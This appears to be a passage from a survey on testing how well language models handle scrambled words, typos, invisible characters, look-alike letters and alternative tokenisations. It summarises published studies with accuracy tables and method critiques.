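Typos did less harm when the model translated from English than when it translated into English. The difference was clearest for languages such as Armenian and Georgian, which have less training text and their own scripts.

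### Scrambled words

*Unnatural Error Correction* (Cao, Kojima and colleagues, 2023) shuffled all the letters of each word, all but the first, or all but the first and last. It used news questions from March to August 2023, which the models of the time were unlikely to have memorised.

One task was to restore the original sentence from a scrambled version. Cao and colleagues counted the single-character edits separating each attempt from the original. With all letters shuffled, the scrambled sentences were on average about 135 edits from the originals. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 reduced this to 4.8, a recovery of 96%, and GPT-3.5-turbo reduced it to 36.9, a recovery of 73%. When the first and last letters of each word stayed in place, recovery was 97% for GPT-4 and 90% for GPT-3.5-turbo.

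In the other task, the models answered a question from a scrambled news text. A model might know the answer without reading the text, so Cao and colleagues also replaced the letters with random ones to make the text unreadable. They then calculated

(scrambled − unreadable) / (clean − unreadable),

where each term is an accuracy. This has the same form as the correction for guessing, but it also subtracts what the model already knew. GPT-4 scored 87.8% on this measure with every word scrambled.

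GPT-4 also coped with scrambled algebra problems from AQuA-RAT, a multiple-choice test with five options. When Cao and colleagues shuffled all the letters but left the digits intact, its accuracy fell from 66.9% to 64.2%, while GPT-3.5-turbo's fell from 52.8% to 29.9%. In one published answer, GPT-4 rewrote the question with the words unscrambled before solving it, which it could not do in a test that allows only a short answer.

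Cao and colleagues could not examine GPT-4's training, but they suggest it may have included a lot of text with errors. To test the idea, they trained Llama-2-13B further on Wikipedia text in which some neighbouring letters were swapped. The model became much better at restoring scrambled words whose first and last letters were in place. Exposure to ordinary errors can therefore help with scrambled words, although the experiment does not show that such exposure explains GPT-4's performance.

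A year later, *Mind Scramble* (Yu, Mao and colleagues, 2024) ran similar tests on eight models. The table gives the accuracy of five of them on GSM8K, the set of English maths problems that MGSM is based on.

| Model | Clean | First letter deleted | Inner letters shuffled | All letters shuffled | Letters reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 59.3 | 37.3 | 29.8 | 6.5 | 1.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.5 | 63.8 | 59.5 | 15.8 | 1.5 |
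| Llama-3.1-70B | 97.0 | 91.8 | 88.0 | 51.3 | 3.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.3 | 82.3 | 79.2 | 45.0 | 25.7 |
| GPT-4o | 91.8 | 90.8 | 89.8 | 82.7 | 68.3 |

The beginning of a word matters more than the end for most of these models. Llama-3.1-8B scored 63.8% when words lost their first letter but 75.8% when they lost their last. This may be one reason MulTypo's errors, which never fall on the first letter, are comparatively mild.

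Reversal was the hardest change, although it loses no information, since reading each word backwards restores the text. Random shuffling loses the order of the letters, though Sperduti and Moreo found that this makes few English words ambiguous. The difficulty for a model therefore depends on more than whether the original can be recovered. Reversal may be harder because it breaks up nearly all short words and letter pairs, while a random shuffle leaves some intact.

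A model that can restore a text cannot always use it. GPT-4o scored 95.3% when Yu and colleagues asked it only to restore the reversed GSM8K problems, but it solved only 68.3% of them.

Scrambling did much less damage on BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage. GPT-4o scored 92.7% with reversed letters and 91.3% on clean text. Yu and colleagues attribute the smaller losses to the simpler logic of the task, but there are other possible explanations. A model that guesses is right about half the time, and a large model may know the answer without the passage. Gemma-2-2B retained 70% of its clean-text score with reversed letters, but this meant a fall from 75.7% to 52.7%, which is barely better than guessing. A test with unreadable passages, like the one Cao and colleagues used, would help to distinguish between these explanations.

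### Comparison with human readers

People can often understand scrambled words, but reading them takes more effort and time. According to Yu and colleagues, 2006 eye-tracking research by Rayner and colleagues found that readers look at scrambled text more often and for longer.

A transformer does roughly the same amount of computation for each token and does not look back at a difficult word as a human reader might, so its extra computation comes mainly from the larger number of tokens. When Yu and colleagues shuffled the inner letters of BoolQ texts, GPT-3.5-turbo processed 46.5% more input tokens and took 18% longer to answer. Testers should therefore record tokens and response time as well as accuracy, because a model may stay accurate but become slower and more expensive.

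People and models both depend heavily on the first letter of a word, but they seem to use context differently. Human readers rely more on the surrounding words when the spelling gives too little help. Wei, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Word Form Matters*, replaced the surrounding words with underscores and found that this hardly changed how well three Llama 3 models recovered a scrambled word in their hidden states. They did not measure how losing context affected the accuracy of the models' answers.

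### Model size and numerical precision

Larger models usually handle damaged text better. Zhao and colleagues found that, with 10% typos, the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 models lost 9.9% of their average score at 1 billion parameters, 5.7% at 4 billion and 3.7% at 12 billion. OLMo 2's losses also shrank with size, from 9.5% to 4.3%. Qwen3 was an exception, as its smallest and largest models both lost 5.7% and the middle one lost 8.2%.

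*Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models* (Ayadi, Daróczi and colleagues, 2026) covered a wider range of model sizes. The researchers made 15 kinds of change to questions from TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, with either 4 or 16 edits per question. The table gives the average accuracy over all 15 kinds, with retention in brackets.

| Model | Clean | 4 edits | 16 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
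| Llama-3.2-1B | 33.8% | 19.2% (57%) | 7.8% (23%) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 54.9% | 38.4% (70%) | 18.9% (34%) |
| Llama-3-8B | 69.1% | 51.9% (75%) | 28.3% (41%) |
| Llama-3-70B | 72.8% | 70.6% (97%) | 50.3% (69%) |

The 8-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter models are only 3.7 points apart on clean questions but 18.7 points apart with 4 edits, so testing only on clean questions would not show most of this difference.

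Quiz questions are short, so 16 edits damage much of the text. "What is the capital of France?" has only 24 letters. The models also had to answer within 20 tokens, which left little room to restore the question first.

The 15 changes include several kinds of typo, emojis, slang, extra words, translated words and leetspeak, which replaces letters with digits or symbols of similar shape, such as 3 for E, 5 for S and @ for a. The averages in the table do not isolate the effect of leetspeak. It suits quiz questions better than maths problems, where a model could mistake a digit that replaces a letter for a quantity.

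Some of the changes alter more than the form of a question. Results also vary widely between the 15 kinds of change, with a standard deviation of 15.6 points for Llama-3-8B with 16 edits. A tester who cares about typos should therefore look at the results for typos rather than the overall average.

The study was mainly about quantisation, which compresses a model by storing its weights with fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 cuts storage to about a quarter. In tests with five quantisation methods, the 4-bit versions of Llama-3-8B were about as accurate on altered questions as the 16-bit original.

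Ayadi and colleagues conclude that quantisation improves robustness, but for a model of a given size, the improvement was in its uncertainty rather than its accuracy. They measured uncertainty by how spread out the model's next-token probabilities were, and checked whether it was higher for wrong answers than for right ones. In some 4-bit versions, uncertainty distinguished wrong answers from right ones better than in the original model.

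Quantisation improves accuracy when memory is limited. A 4-bit version of Qwen3-8B needs about 3.8 gigabytes for its weights, slightly less than the 4.1 gigabytes of an 8-bit Qwen3-4B, but has twice as many parameters. For a given amount of memory, 4-bit models were the most accurate on altered questions. At 2 bits, the models' predictions changed too much for the extra parameters to compensate.

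A model's uncertainty is an unreliable sign that it has misread a question. For Llama-3-8B, the probability that a wrong answer came with more uncertainty than a right one was 71.5% on clean text and 64.0% with 16 edits. For the more accurate 70-billion-parameter model, it was 50.3% on clean text, which is close to chance, and 59.5% with 16 edits.

### Instruction tuning and worked examples

Zhao and colleagues report that instruction tuning raises scores on clean text but may make models more brittle. Their evidence is that the tuned models often lost at least as many points as the base models. With 40% typos, for example, the tuned Gemma 3 models' MGSM scores fell from about 48% to 33%.

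Comparing models by points lost favours the weaker model, which has fewer points to lose. The tuned Gemma models lost 15 points and had a retention of 69%. A base model that fell from 30% to 18% would lose only 12 points but have a retention of 60%. A tester would have to compare retention as well to show that tuning makes a model more brittle.

Increasing the number of worked examples in the prompt from zero to three raised the scores of Gemma 3 and Qwen3, but the gap between their scores on clean and misspelt questions stayed almost the same.

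### Rearranged sentences

Turning a sentence from active to passive changes its word order but normally keeps its meaning, as when "The dog bit the man" becomes "The man was bitten by the dog". Swapping the nouns to give "The man bit the dog" changes the meaning, so it can serve as a control. When asked who was hurt, a model that understands the sentences answers "the man" for the first two and "the dog" for the third.

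Rewriting a sentence in the passive can change its meaning. "Every student read one book" can mean that each student read a different book, while "One book was read by every student" suggests that they all read the same one. Sentences with words such as "every", "one" or "not" need checking by hand.

Putting a question in the passive keeps its important words, but replacing words with synonyms can remove a term that the answer depends on. In a statistics exam, for instance, a "significant" result is not the same as an "important" one. Testers should therefore report grammatical changes and word substitutions separately.

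Shuffling words or sentences is a much rougher change. Yu and colleagues tried both on GSM8K.

| Model | Clean | All letters in each word shuffled | Neighbouring words swapped | All words shuffled | Sentences shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.5 | 15.8 | 64.3 | 25.0 | 69.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 97.0 | 51.3 | 82.5 | 54.3 | 89.3 |
| GPT-4o | 91.8 | 82.7 | 85.0 | 56.3 | 82.8 |

GPT-4o handled shuffled letters far better than shuffled words. "Ann gave Ben three apples" and "Ben gave Ann three apples" contain the same words, so once the words are in random order, no reader can tell which sentence was meant. A wrong answer in such a case does not show a failure of semantic invariance. Shuffling sentences causes a milder form of the same problem, because a sentence like "She then gave away half" depends on the sentences before it.

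GPT-4o scored 92.0% on BoolQ with all words shuffled, slightly above its score on the unshuffled text. A high score on shuffled words does not prove understanding, because the model may have answered from a few key words or from information learned in training.

In a medical exam test by Yang and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, sometimes changed its answers even when the reworded questions kept their original meaning. Some of those changes may have been random.

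### What to expect at each strength

In the tests by Zhao and colleagues, light damage, meaning up to about one typo in ten words, lowered the average scores of the instruction-tuned models by 3.7% to 9.9%, depending on the model. A small test can easily miss such a drop. Suppose a model answers 200 of 250 questions correctly and typos lower its score by 4%, or 8 answers. If 20 right answers became wrong and 12 wrong ones became right, McNemar's statistic would be 8² / 32 = 2.0, too low to be significant. With 1,000 questions and the same proportions, it would be 8.0, which is significant.

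Moderate damage, such as shuffling the inner letters of words, shows the differences between models most clearly. On GSM8K, retention under this damage was 50% for Gemma-2-2B, 70% for Llama-3.1-8B, 91% for Llama-3.1-70B and 98% for GPT-4o. Even a fairly small test can detect differences this large.

Severe damage, such as fully shuffling or reversing words, brings small models' maths scores close to zero, so the test can no longer rank them. Low scores on such text are also a poor guide to how models handle ordinary typos. Llama-3.1-70B solved only 3.6% of problems with reversed words but about 95% when each word had an extra letter at the start or end. Errors that an attacker chooses need a separate test.

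Several of these results are for models that newer ones have replaced. Cao and colleagues found that only GPT-4 could read fully scrambled text almost perfectly, but they compared it with other models from 2023. The accuracy figures for reversed words and shuffled sentences are for models from 2024. Ayadi and colleagues published their study in 2026, but its main results are for Llama 3 models from 2024. The typo results for Gemma 3, Qwen3 and OLMo 2 are more recent, but none of those models has more than 13 billion parameters. Testers can reuse the methods on current large models, but the scores may differ.

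## Testing with inserted characters and look-alike letters

Unlike typing errors, invisible characters and look-alike letters usually go unnoticed by readers. A test can also fit far more of them into a text. For example, it can put several invisible characters after every letter without making the text harder to read.

### A hidden character after every letter

The most thorough test of inserted characters is in *Understanding the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbation* (Zhuo et al., ICML 2026), which puts one, two or three invisible Unicode characters after every character of a question. The method was originally meant to discourage students from copying online exam questions into a chatbot. Here ◦ again marks a hidden character, so "swan" becomes "s◦w◦a◦n◦" with one per letter and "s◦◦◦w◦◦◦a◦◦◦n◦◦◦" with three.

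The table gives each model's percentage accuracy on GSM8K with and without a reasoning mode, in which the model works through a problem at length before answering. DeepSeek-Reasoner and DeepSeek-Chat are the two modes of DeepSeek-V3.1.

| Model | Clean | 1 per character | 2 per character | 3 per character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 94.4 | 88.5 | 80.0 | 70.6 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 96.3 | 82.2 | 61.0 | 32.8 |
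| Qwen3-235B, reasoning | 96.4 | 79.8 | 52.2 | 36.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 94.8 | 66.3 | 34.3 | 19.9 |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning | 95.6 | 57.5 | 7.0 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 94.1 | 43.4 | 4.7 | 2.6 |

All six score within 2.5 points of each other on clean text. With three hidden characters per letter, DeepSeek-Reasoner retains 75% of its score, while Qwen3-30B retains only 2% to 3%, with or without reasoning. Reasoning helps only while the model can still read some of the text. It adds 14 points to Qwen3-30B's score at one hidden character per letter but nothing at three, where it still more than doubles DeepSeek's score.

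The researchers ran DeepSeek and Qwen3-235B through the developers' online services, which could have deleted some of the hidden characters. The services can't have deleted all of them, since accuracy fell with each added character.

Programming problems proved harder. Zhuo and colleagues took them from official contests on Luogu, a Chinese site that scores submitted programs automatically. One hidden character per letter lowered DeepSeek-Reasoner's score from 60.8 to 52.6, and three lowered it to 40.8. Qwen3-30B with reasoning fell from 53.2 to 17.2 and then to 0.8. With one per letter, Qwen3-30B kept 32% of its original score on the contest problems, compared with 60% on GSM8K. How well the method deters cheating depends on which chatbot the student uses, because DeepSeek-Reasoner kept two thirds of its contest score even with three hidden characters per letter, the highest number tested.

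### Separating the broken words from the noise

Hidden characters between every pair of letters stop the tokeniser from merging the letters into words as it normally would, so the model receives "swan" as single letters. They also fill the text with noise, which makes up two thirds of the characters when there are two hidden characters per letter. The share of bytes is higher. The zero-width space, for example, takes three bytes, so even one per letter makes three quarters of the bytes noise.

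To measure the first effect alone, Zhuo and colleagues gave the models clean GSM8K questions in character-level tokenisation.

| Model | Canonical tokens | Character-level tokens | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 95.6 | 93.0 | 97% |
| Qwen3-30B | 94.1 | 91.4 | 97% |
| Qwen3-14B | 94.6 | 91.5 | 97% |
| Qwen3-8B | 93.2 | 86.8 | 93% |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.9 | 86.4 | 95% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 85.3 | 58.6 | 69% |
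| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.9 | 24.0 | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 93.6 | 88.3 | 94% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.8 | 69.6 | 84% |

Splitting words into letters lowers the larger models' accuracy only slightly. Qwen3-30B without reasoning appears in both tables, which show that it loses 2.7 points from the splitting and another 48 from adding one hidden character per letter. For Llama-3.1-70B, the losses are 5.3 and 78.3 points, and its accuracy with one hidden character per letter was only 10.0%.

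These divisions are approximate because the two effects may make each other worse. A model might cope with single letters when they are adjacent but fail when something separates them, and then neither effect has a fixed size. Splitting text into single letters seriously harms very small models even without noise. Qwen3-0.6B loses more than half its accuracy this way, so a low score on text with hidden characters would be weak evidence of how it handles noise.

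### What makes the noise worse

Irregular noise lowers accuracy more than regular noise, at least when few characters are inserted. When Zhuo and colleagues inserted exactly one hidden character after each letter, Qwen3-30B solved 43.4% of the problems without reasoning and 57.5% with it. When the number varied randomly from zero to two, accuracy fell to 25.8% without reasoning and 45.7% with it, though the average number inserted was about the same. At an average of two per letter, the difference disappeared because accuracy without reasoning was already near zero, at 4.7% with exactly two and 5.5% with one to three. Using a wider variety of inserted characters also lowered accuracy.

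Noise lowers accuracy more in longer texts. To show this without changing the maths problems, the researchers put an irrelevant story before each one, about an arcade-game player whom the staff ask to solve it. They used three lengths of story, and accuracy on the same problems fell as the amount of noised text grew. Anyone repeating this test should also run the stories without noise, since irrelevant text can lower a model's maths score by itself.

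Qwen and DeepSeek received their instructions in Chinese and Llama in English, so the gap between Qwen3-30B and Llama-3.1-70B (43.4% against 10.0%) may be partly due to the language of the instructions. The same dose also adds different amounts of noise per word in different scripts. One hidden character per written character adds five to the English word "water" but only one to its Chinese equivalent, 水. Testers comparing languages should therefore report noise per word as well as per character.

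Zhuo and colleagues also inserted visible characters, and found that one "A" after every letter did more harm than two. The difference comes from the tokeniser. With one A per letter, "not" becomes "nAoAtA", and a tokeniser may join an A to the letter after it to produce "At", a real word with its own meaning. With two per letter, the string is "nAAoAAtAA", and the tokeniser can join the two As in each pair, which leaves n, o and t as separate tokens between identical pieces of noise. The original letters are then easier to find, even though the string contains more noise. To judge the strength of a test, a tester should therefore look at the resulting tokens as well as the number of inserted characters.

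### Rewriting the question first

Models sometimes write out a clean version of a noisy question before solving it. Zhuo and colleagues sorted the answers into those with an accurate clean version, those with a faulty one, and those with none. In one example, the question says that a robe takes 2 bolts of blue fibre and half that much white fibre, and asks for the total, which is 3. One faulty version changed "robe" to "robot" and "bolts" to "balls", and the model answered 2.

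With one hidden character per letter and no reasoning, Qwen3-30B wrote an accurate clean version of the text in 22.4% of its answers. Telling the model that the text contained meaningless invisible characters, and to remove them first, raised the share to 82.2%. Adding a worked example raised it to 87.5%. With three hidden characters per letter, the share rose from 0.2% to only 5.2% with the instructions alone and 5.6% with the example added.

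Better rewriting went with better answers. The next table gives the accuracy of Llama-3.1-70B on GSM8K, which was 93.6% on clean text.

| Prompt | 1 per character | 2 per character | 3 per character |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction about noise | 10.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Asked to remove the noise first | 16.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Shown a worked example | 50.8 | 3.3 | 1.0 |

With one inserted character per letter, Llama could evidently recover far more of the text than its unprompted score suggested. After seeing the example, it solved 80% of the problems it restored accurately and 22% of those it restored incorrectly. Part of that gap may arise because short, simple questions are easier both to restore and to solve. The improvement from 10.0% to 50.8% is stronger evidence that rewriting helps, because only the prompt changed. But the example also showed the model what the noise looks like, so rewriting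 may not account for all of the improvement.

Qwen3-30B sorted the answers, and it seems to have accepted too many restorations as accurate. In a further test with typos in every word of the questions, Qwen3-30B was judged to have restored 16.2% of the questions accurately. It solved only 3.3% of those restored questions, compared with 94.1% of clean ones, so many of the restorations probably contained mistakes that changed the problem.

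That test also covered shuffled letters. Across all three groups combined, Qwen3-30B without reasoning solved 38.5% of the problems when the letters in every word were shuffled, close to its 43.4% with one hidden character per letter. With typos in every word, it solved about 1%. The typos destroyed information by replacing letters with neighbouring keys or similar-looking symbols, whereas shuffling and insertion keep all the letters.

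A model could recover the text by applying a rule, skipping each noise character and copying the next letter, or by inferring each word from everything around it. Zhuo and colleagues favour the second explanation because the rewritten questions consist of ordinary whole-word tokens, whereas letter-by-letter copying might be expected to produce single letters. Accuracy also fell with length, although a rule that works on ten words should work equally well on a hundred.

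The length effect is the better argument, because models learn from text in canonical tokenisation and so have a strong habit of writing whole words. A model could skip the noise by a rule, assemble the word internally and still write it as one token. The researchers also compared the hidden states of Qwen3-30B for clean and noisy versions of one GSM8K problem, and the similarity declined as the model read more of the noisy text. This is consistent with a process that gradually becomes less effective, but one problem is a small sample. In Qwen3-14B, they found attention heads that attended mainly to the real characters even with three hidden characters per letter, so some filtering happens inside the network.

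### What look-alike letters do to the tokens

Linguists and security researchers call look-alike characters homoglyphs. *Data interference* (2025), a study of how such characters distort collections of text, describes them as widespread on social media, so they can appear in a model's input even when no one is testing it.

Replacing the o in "young" with the Cyrillic о (U+043E) turns one token into five under the toy vocabulary from the first section. The merge of o and u no longer applies, nor do the merges that depend on it, so only n and g still join. The Cyrillic letter isn't in the vocabulary, so the tokeniser falls back on its two bytes, and the model receives y, two byte tokens, u and "ng". A real vocabulary probably has a token for the Cyrillic о, a common letter in Russian, which would reduce the count to four or fewer.

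In either case, the model's input doesn't show that the two letters have the same shape. The model has to learn from its training text that people sometimes use one letter for the other, or work out the word from its context. What it has learned about the foreign letter may even mislead it. For example, the Cyrillic р looks like a Latin p but stands for the sound r.

In other respects, a look-alike letter does damage similar to that of an ordinary wrong letter. It replaces one character and adds none, so the noise never outnumbers the content as it does with hidden characters. But misspellings are probably much more common in training text than words that mix alphabets, and so is leetspeak, whose substitutions readers can see.

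### The 2021 attacks

Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021) showed in *Bad Characters* that language systems of the time handled such input badly. They used look-alikes, invisible characters, and control characters that reorder text or hide deleted letters on screen. Their targets included translation systems, search engines and sentiment classifiers, among them commercial products from Microsoft and Google and open models from Facebook and IBM.

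A single change could significantly reduce a vulnerable system's performance, and three made most such systems useless in practice. For example, a Cyrillic а in "paypal" misled Google Translate. These results show what an attacker can achieve by choosing the change, not how much harm a stray character in copied text would do.

Part of the weakness came from the vocabularies. Some older systems replaced every character missing from their vocabulary with the same "unknown" token, so they could not distinguish a rare look-alike from any other missing character. Tokenisers that fall back on bytes preserve the character's identity, which the model may then be able to use.

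### Look-alikes in program code

Newer tests are harder to interpret than the 2021 work. In *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024, revised 2025), Wen, Zhu and Chen gave three OpenAI models 300 JavaScript programs, each with a description, and asked whether each program matched its description. The right answer was always "Yes". They altered 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the alterable characters, starting from the beginning of the program. Every model answered "Yes" for all the unaltered programs. The next table gives the share of "Yes" answers for the altered programs across all five levels of alteration.

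| Model | Look-alikes | Invisible characters |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, June 2023 | 71% | 55% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, January 2024 | 69% | 58% |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 0.7% | 1.0% |

Look-alikes seem to have harmed the GPT-3.5 models' performance less than invisible characters did. However, many characters in a program have no exact look-alike, and the percentages for look-alikes count only those that do, so a "100%" program contained fewer changes than its counterpart with invisible characters. Wen and colleagues acknowledge this and call the comparison inconclusive.

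GPT-4o answered "No" nearly every time, even when only a fifth of the eligible characters had changed. Wen and colleagues think it detected the special characters and rejected the code, perhaps because of a safeguard that the older models lacked. They don't take the result as a sign that GPT-4o understands code less well than GPT-3.5.

Every program in the test had a correct description, so a model could score 100% by always answering "Yes" and 0% by always answering "No". Adding an equal number of mismatched pairs would show whether a model can still tell right descriptions from wrong ones. The "No" answers are also defensible. JavaScript does not recognise the keyword "return" if one of its letters is replaced with a Cyrillic look-alike, so a program altered in this way usually won't run, and it is reasonable to say that it doesn't do what the description promises. Asking the model to describe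 the program's apparent purpose would be a fairer test of comprehension.

### Look-alike digits and familiar questions

In *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems*, Alexander, Juneja and colleagues (2026) wanted homework questions that students could read but chatbots would get wrong. Swapping letters for look-alikes alone did not achieve this. ChatGPT and Gemini still answered a well-known question about rational and irrational numbers when nearly all its characters had been replaced and people found it hard to read.

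The models may have recognised the question from textbooks, so this result is weaker evidence of semantic robustness than it looks. When the researchers deleted the word "rational" from the phrase "nonzero rational number", the models put it back without comment and proved the textbook statement. Deleting the word changes the answer, because the product of a nonzero number and an irrational number can be rational (√2 × √2 = 2).

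Look-alike digits showed the same habit more clearly. One classic puzzle asks how to measure 4 gallons of water with an 8-gallon jug and two smaller ones. Alexander and colleagues replaced the 8 with a character that people read as a 6, but Gemini still solved the puzzle for an 8-gallon jug. In another question, they put a look-alike 7 in front of x, and ChatGPT treated "7x" as "x", as in the familiar version. The surrounding words usually identify a damaged "swan", but they don't show whether a jug holds 6 gallons or 8, so a model that fails to read the digit fills it in from memory.

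Replacing more characters with look-alikes sometimes did less harm. When four 7s were replaced in a sum that began 7/2 + 7/4 + 7/8, ChatGPT read the look-alikes as π. This was the wrong number, but ChatGPT kept the structure of the sum, factored out π and used the right method. With one look-alike, it treated some symbols as display errors and solved the textbook series, which has a 1 in place of each 7.

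The researchers got a wrong answer to all 69 text-only questions they tried, in an average of 1.5 attempts for ChatGPT and 1.7 for Gemini. This isn't a failure rate, because they kept changing each question until the model failed, and they favoured look-alikes that the models had already failed to identify. The smallest number of replaced characters was zero, so at least one failure needed no look-alike. The researchers don't name the model versions or report accuracy on the unaltered questions.

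The examples still point to a risk in tests that use public questions. GSM8K has been available since 2021, and a model that partly recognises a noisy problem could answer it from memory and so seem better at reading noisy text than it is. To prevent this, a tester can change the names and quantities in each question, work out the new answers, and then add the hidden characters or look-alike letters.

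## Testing the same text split into different tokens

Retokenisation is a cleaner test than typos or invisible characters because it changes the tokens without changing any characters in the text. If a model's answer then changes, the tokens must be responsible, unless the system also varies its answers at random. Jain, Day and Can (2026) call retokenisation "unusually clean" for this reason in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*.

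### Drawing a fair sample of tokenisations

The left-to-right weighting that Zheng and colleagues apply to each canonical token gives every split the same probability, and the proof is short. If W(i) is the number of ways to split the rest of the token from position i onward, the program moves from position i to position j with probability W(j)/W(i). A split with cuts at positions a and b therefore has the probability

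W(a)/W(0) × W(b)/W(a) × 1/W(b) = 1/W(0).

Everything except W(0) cancels, wherever the cuts fall.

Ghosh and Jyothi use the same weighting but apply it to a graph of the whole text. The points of the graph are the positions between characters. An arrow runs from one position to a later one if the characters between them form a token in the vocabulary. Every path from the beginning of the text to its end is a tokenisation.

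The graph includes tokenisations that Zheng's method can't produce. If the canonical tokenisation of "notable" is "not / able", splitting those tokens can produce "no / t / able" but not "no / table", because "table" contains letters from both original tokens.

A simpler program repeatedly replaces a token with two shorter ones. Steger and colleagues found that this favours some tokenisations over others with the same number of tokens. Under the toy vocabulary from the first section, "young" can be split into four tokens in two ways, "y / ou / n / g" and "y / o / u / ng". If the program picks at random among the tokens it can still split, it produces the first one three times out of four, because more sequences of splits lead to it.

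Repeated pair-splitting can also miss tokenisations. Suppose a vocabulary contains "revolution", "re", "ol", "ution" and the individual letters. No single cut divides "revolution" into two vocabulary entries, so the program can't make a first split and never reaches "re / v / ol / ution".

### How much accuracy survives in English

Zheng and colleagues tested three instruction-tuned models on 20 English benchmarks. Eleven were multiple-choice, and the models wrote their own answers in the other nine. The table gives the average retention.

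| Model | Random, all tests | Random, multiple-choice | Random, written answers | Characters, all tests | Characters, multiple-choice | Characters, written answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 93.4% | 92.4% | 94.6% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 92.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 85.6% | 90.3% | 79.4% | 76.8% | 82.7% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 71.2% | 75.4% | 62.0% | 59.2% | 65.4% |

In these results, accuracy fell far less than the models' lack of training on such splits would suggest. The models that scored higher with canonical tokens also kept more of their accuracy with the alternative ones, although three models are too few to establish a rule. Zhuo and colleagues saw a similar tendency among Qwen3 models of different sizes when they split maths problems into single letters.

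The effect varied widely between tests, which the averages do not show. With character-level tokens, Qwen's score did not drop on DROP, which asks questions about a passage. On Winograd, which asks what a pronoun refers to, its score fell from 72.4% to 45.8%. Each Winograd question has two options, so this was no better than guessing, which would score about 50%.

The multiple-choice averages also include credit for guessing. On COPA, a two-option test about causes and effects, OLMo-2 fell from 93.8% to 60.2%. It retained 64% of its score but only 23% of its margin above the 50% expected from guessing. On Winogrande, a harder version of Winograd, Qwen scored 46.0% with canonical tokens, which is below chance, so its 90% retention under random tokenisation is meaningless.

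Zheng and colleagues used AlpacaEval, in which a judge model compares two responses to the same request, to estimate the quality of the longer responses. They compared each model's responses to retokenised requests with its own responses to the same requests tokenised normally, so a score of 50% means no loss of quality. With character-level tokens, Qwen scored 48.2%, Llama 42.5% and OLMo-2 38.7%.

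Performance generally fell as the tokens became shorter. Zheng and colleagues found a significant negative rank correlation between retention and the length ratio when they averaged over tasks (p = 0.003). A claim that a model tolerates random tokenisation therefore needs to include the length ratio, because a test with only a few extra splits is much easier to pass.

The measured loss may also depend on how the test elicits an answer. Steger and colleagues tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on six standard multiple-choice sets with three extra cuts per canonical token, and it lost 1.2 to 5.2 points. On the five sets that both studies used, Zheng and colleagues' Llama model lost 9.6 to 14.2 points under random tokenisation. Steger and colleagues showed the model ten solved examples and scored the probability it gave to each option, whereas Zheng and colleagues had it write out its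 choice. Some of the larger loss may therefore come from the model failing to answer in the required form. The two studies also sampled tokenisations differently.

The same 8-billion-parameter model had more trouble with puzzles about the letters inside words, where its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 72.3%. Steger and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on such puzzles using only canonical tokens, and its accuracy fell by 29.8% when they tested it with uniformly sampled tokenisations.

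### When a different split helps

Canonical tokens are not always the best input for a model. Zheng and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on four tasks they built, where they expected a different split to make spelling or digits easier to use.

| Task | Alternative split | Canonical | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count a letter in a word | Single characters | 66.5 | 73.5 |
| Find words whose initials spell a given string | Single characters | 49.7 | 57.4 |
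| Choose the right description of a program | Single characters | 68.6 | 82.9 |
| Add or subtract ten-digit numbers | Groups of three digits from the right | 36.5 | 70.2 |

A plausible explanation for the arithmetic result is that Llama's tokeniser groups digits from the left, which makes a group's place value depend on the length of the number. It splits 8492079913 into 849 / 207 / 991 / 3, where 849 stands for 849 times ten million, but at the start of a nine-digit number 849 stands for 849 million. Grouping from the right gives 8 / 492 / 079 / 913, as in a number written with commas, so the last group always counts ones, the group before it thousands, and so on.

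It is less clear why single characters should help with programs. The 14-point gain is very unlikely to be chance, because the task had 4,800 questions. Zheng and colleagues suggest that single characters give the model more direct access to spelling. But they don't help with spelling in general. On CUTE, a benchmark that asks models to manipulate letters, words and sentences, Llama lost 15.3 points with character-level tokens.

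Large gains also violate semantic invariance. A tester who looks only for losses would miss them, and in an average over many tasks they could cancel out the losses.

### Where the ability comes from in training

The developers of the OLMo 2 and Tulu 3 models published a version after each stage of training, so Zheng and colleagues could see when the models became able to handle character-level tokens. They gave each version requests split into these tokens and measured spelling by the share of words in its responses that were among the 10,000 most common in English.

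The base models scored at most 0.317. When someone who liked to host guests asked for a recipe, one base model began its answer with "I aam glade tio hear". The answer mentioned guests and the home, so the model had picked up the topic of the request, but it misspelt many words. Most of the improvement came with supervised fine-tuning, the first stage of instruction tuning.

Fine-tuning differs from earlier training in several ways. To find out which one matters, Zheng and colleagues repeatedly fine-tuned the Llama-3.2-1B base model, changing one thing at a time.

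| Version of the fine-tuning | Response to character-level requests |
|---|---|
| Standard | Mostly fluent (spelling 0.786) |
| The model also learns to predict the request | Still fluent |
| Plain "Question" and "Answer" labels replace the chat format | Still fluent |
| No labels; the response follows the request directly | Incoherent (spelling 0.070) |
| Chat format kept, but the "request" is the first part of the response | Incoherent (spelling 0.181) |

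In the second version, the model stayed fluent after learning to predict requests as well as responses. This is evidence against the idea that an instruction-tuned model doesn't copy the form of the request because it was trained on the response alone. The last two versions suggest that the model needs both a marked boundary and training text with a request before the boundary and a reply after it. When the text merely continues across the boundary, training doesn't teach the model that the two sides can differ in style.

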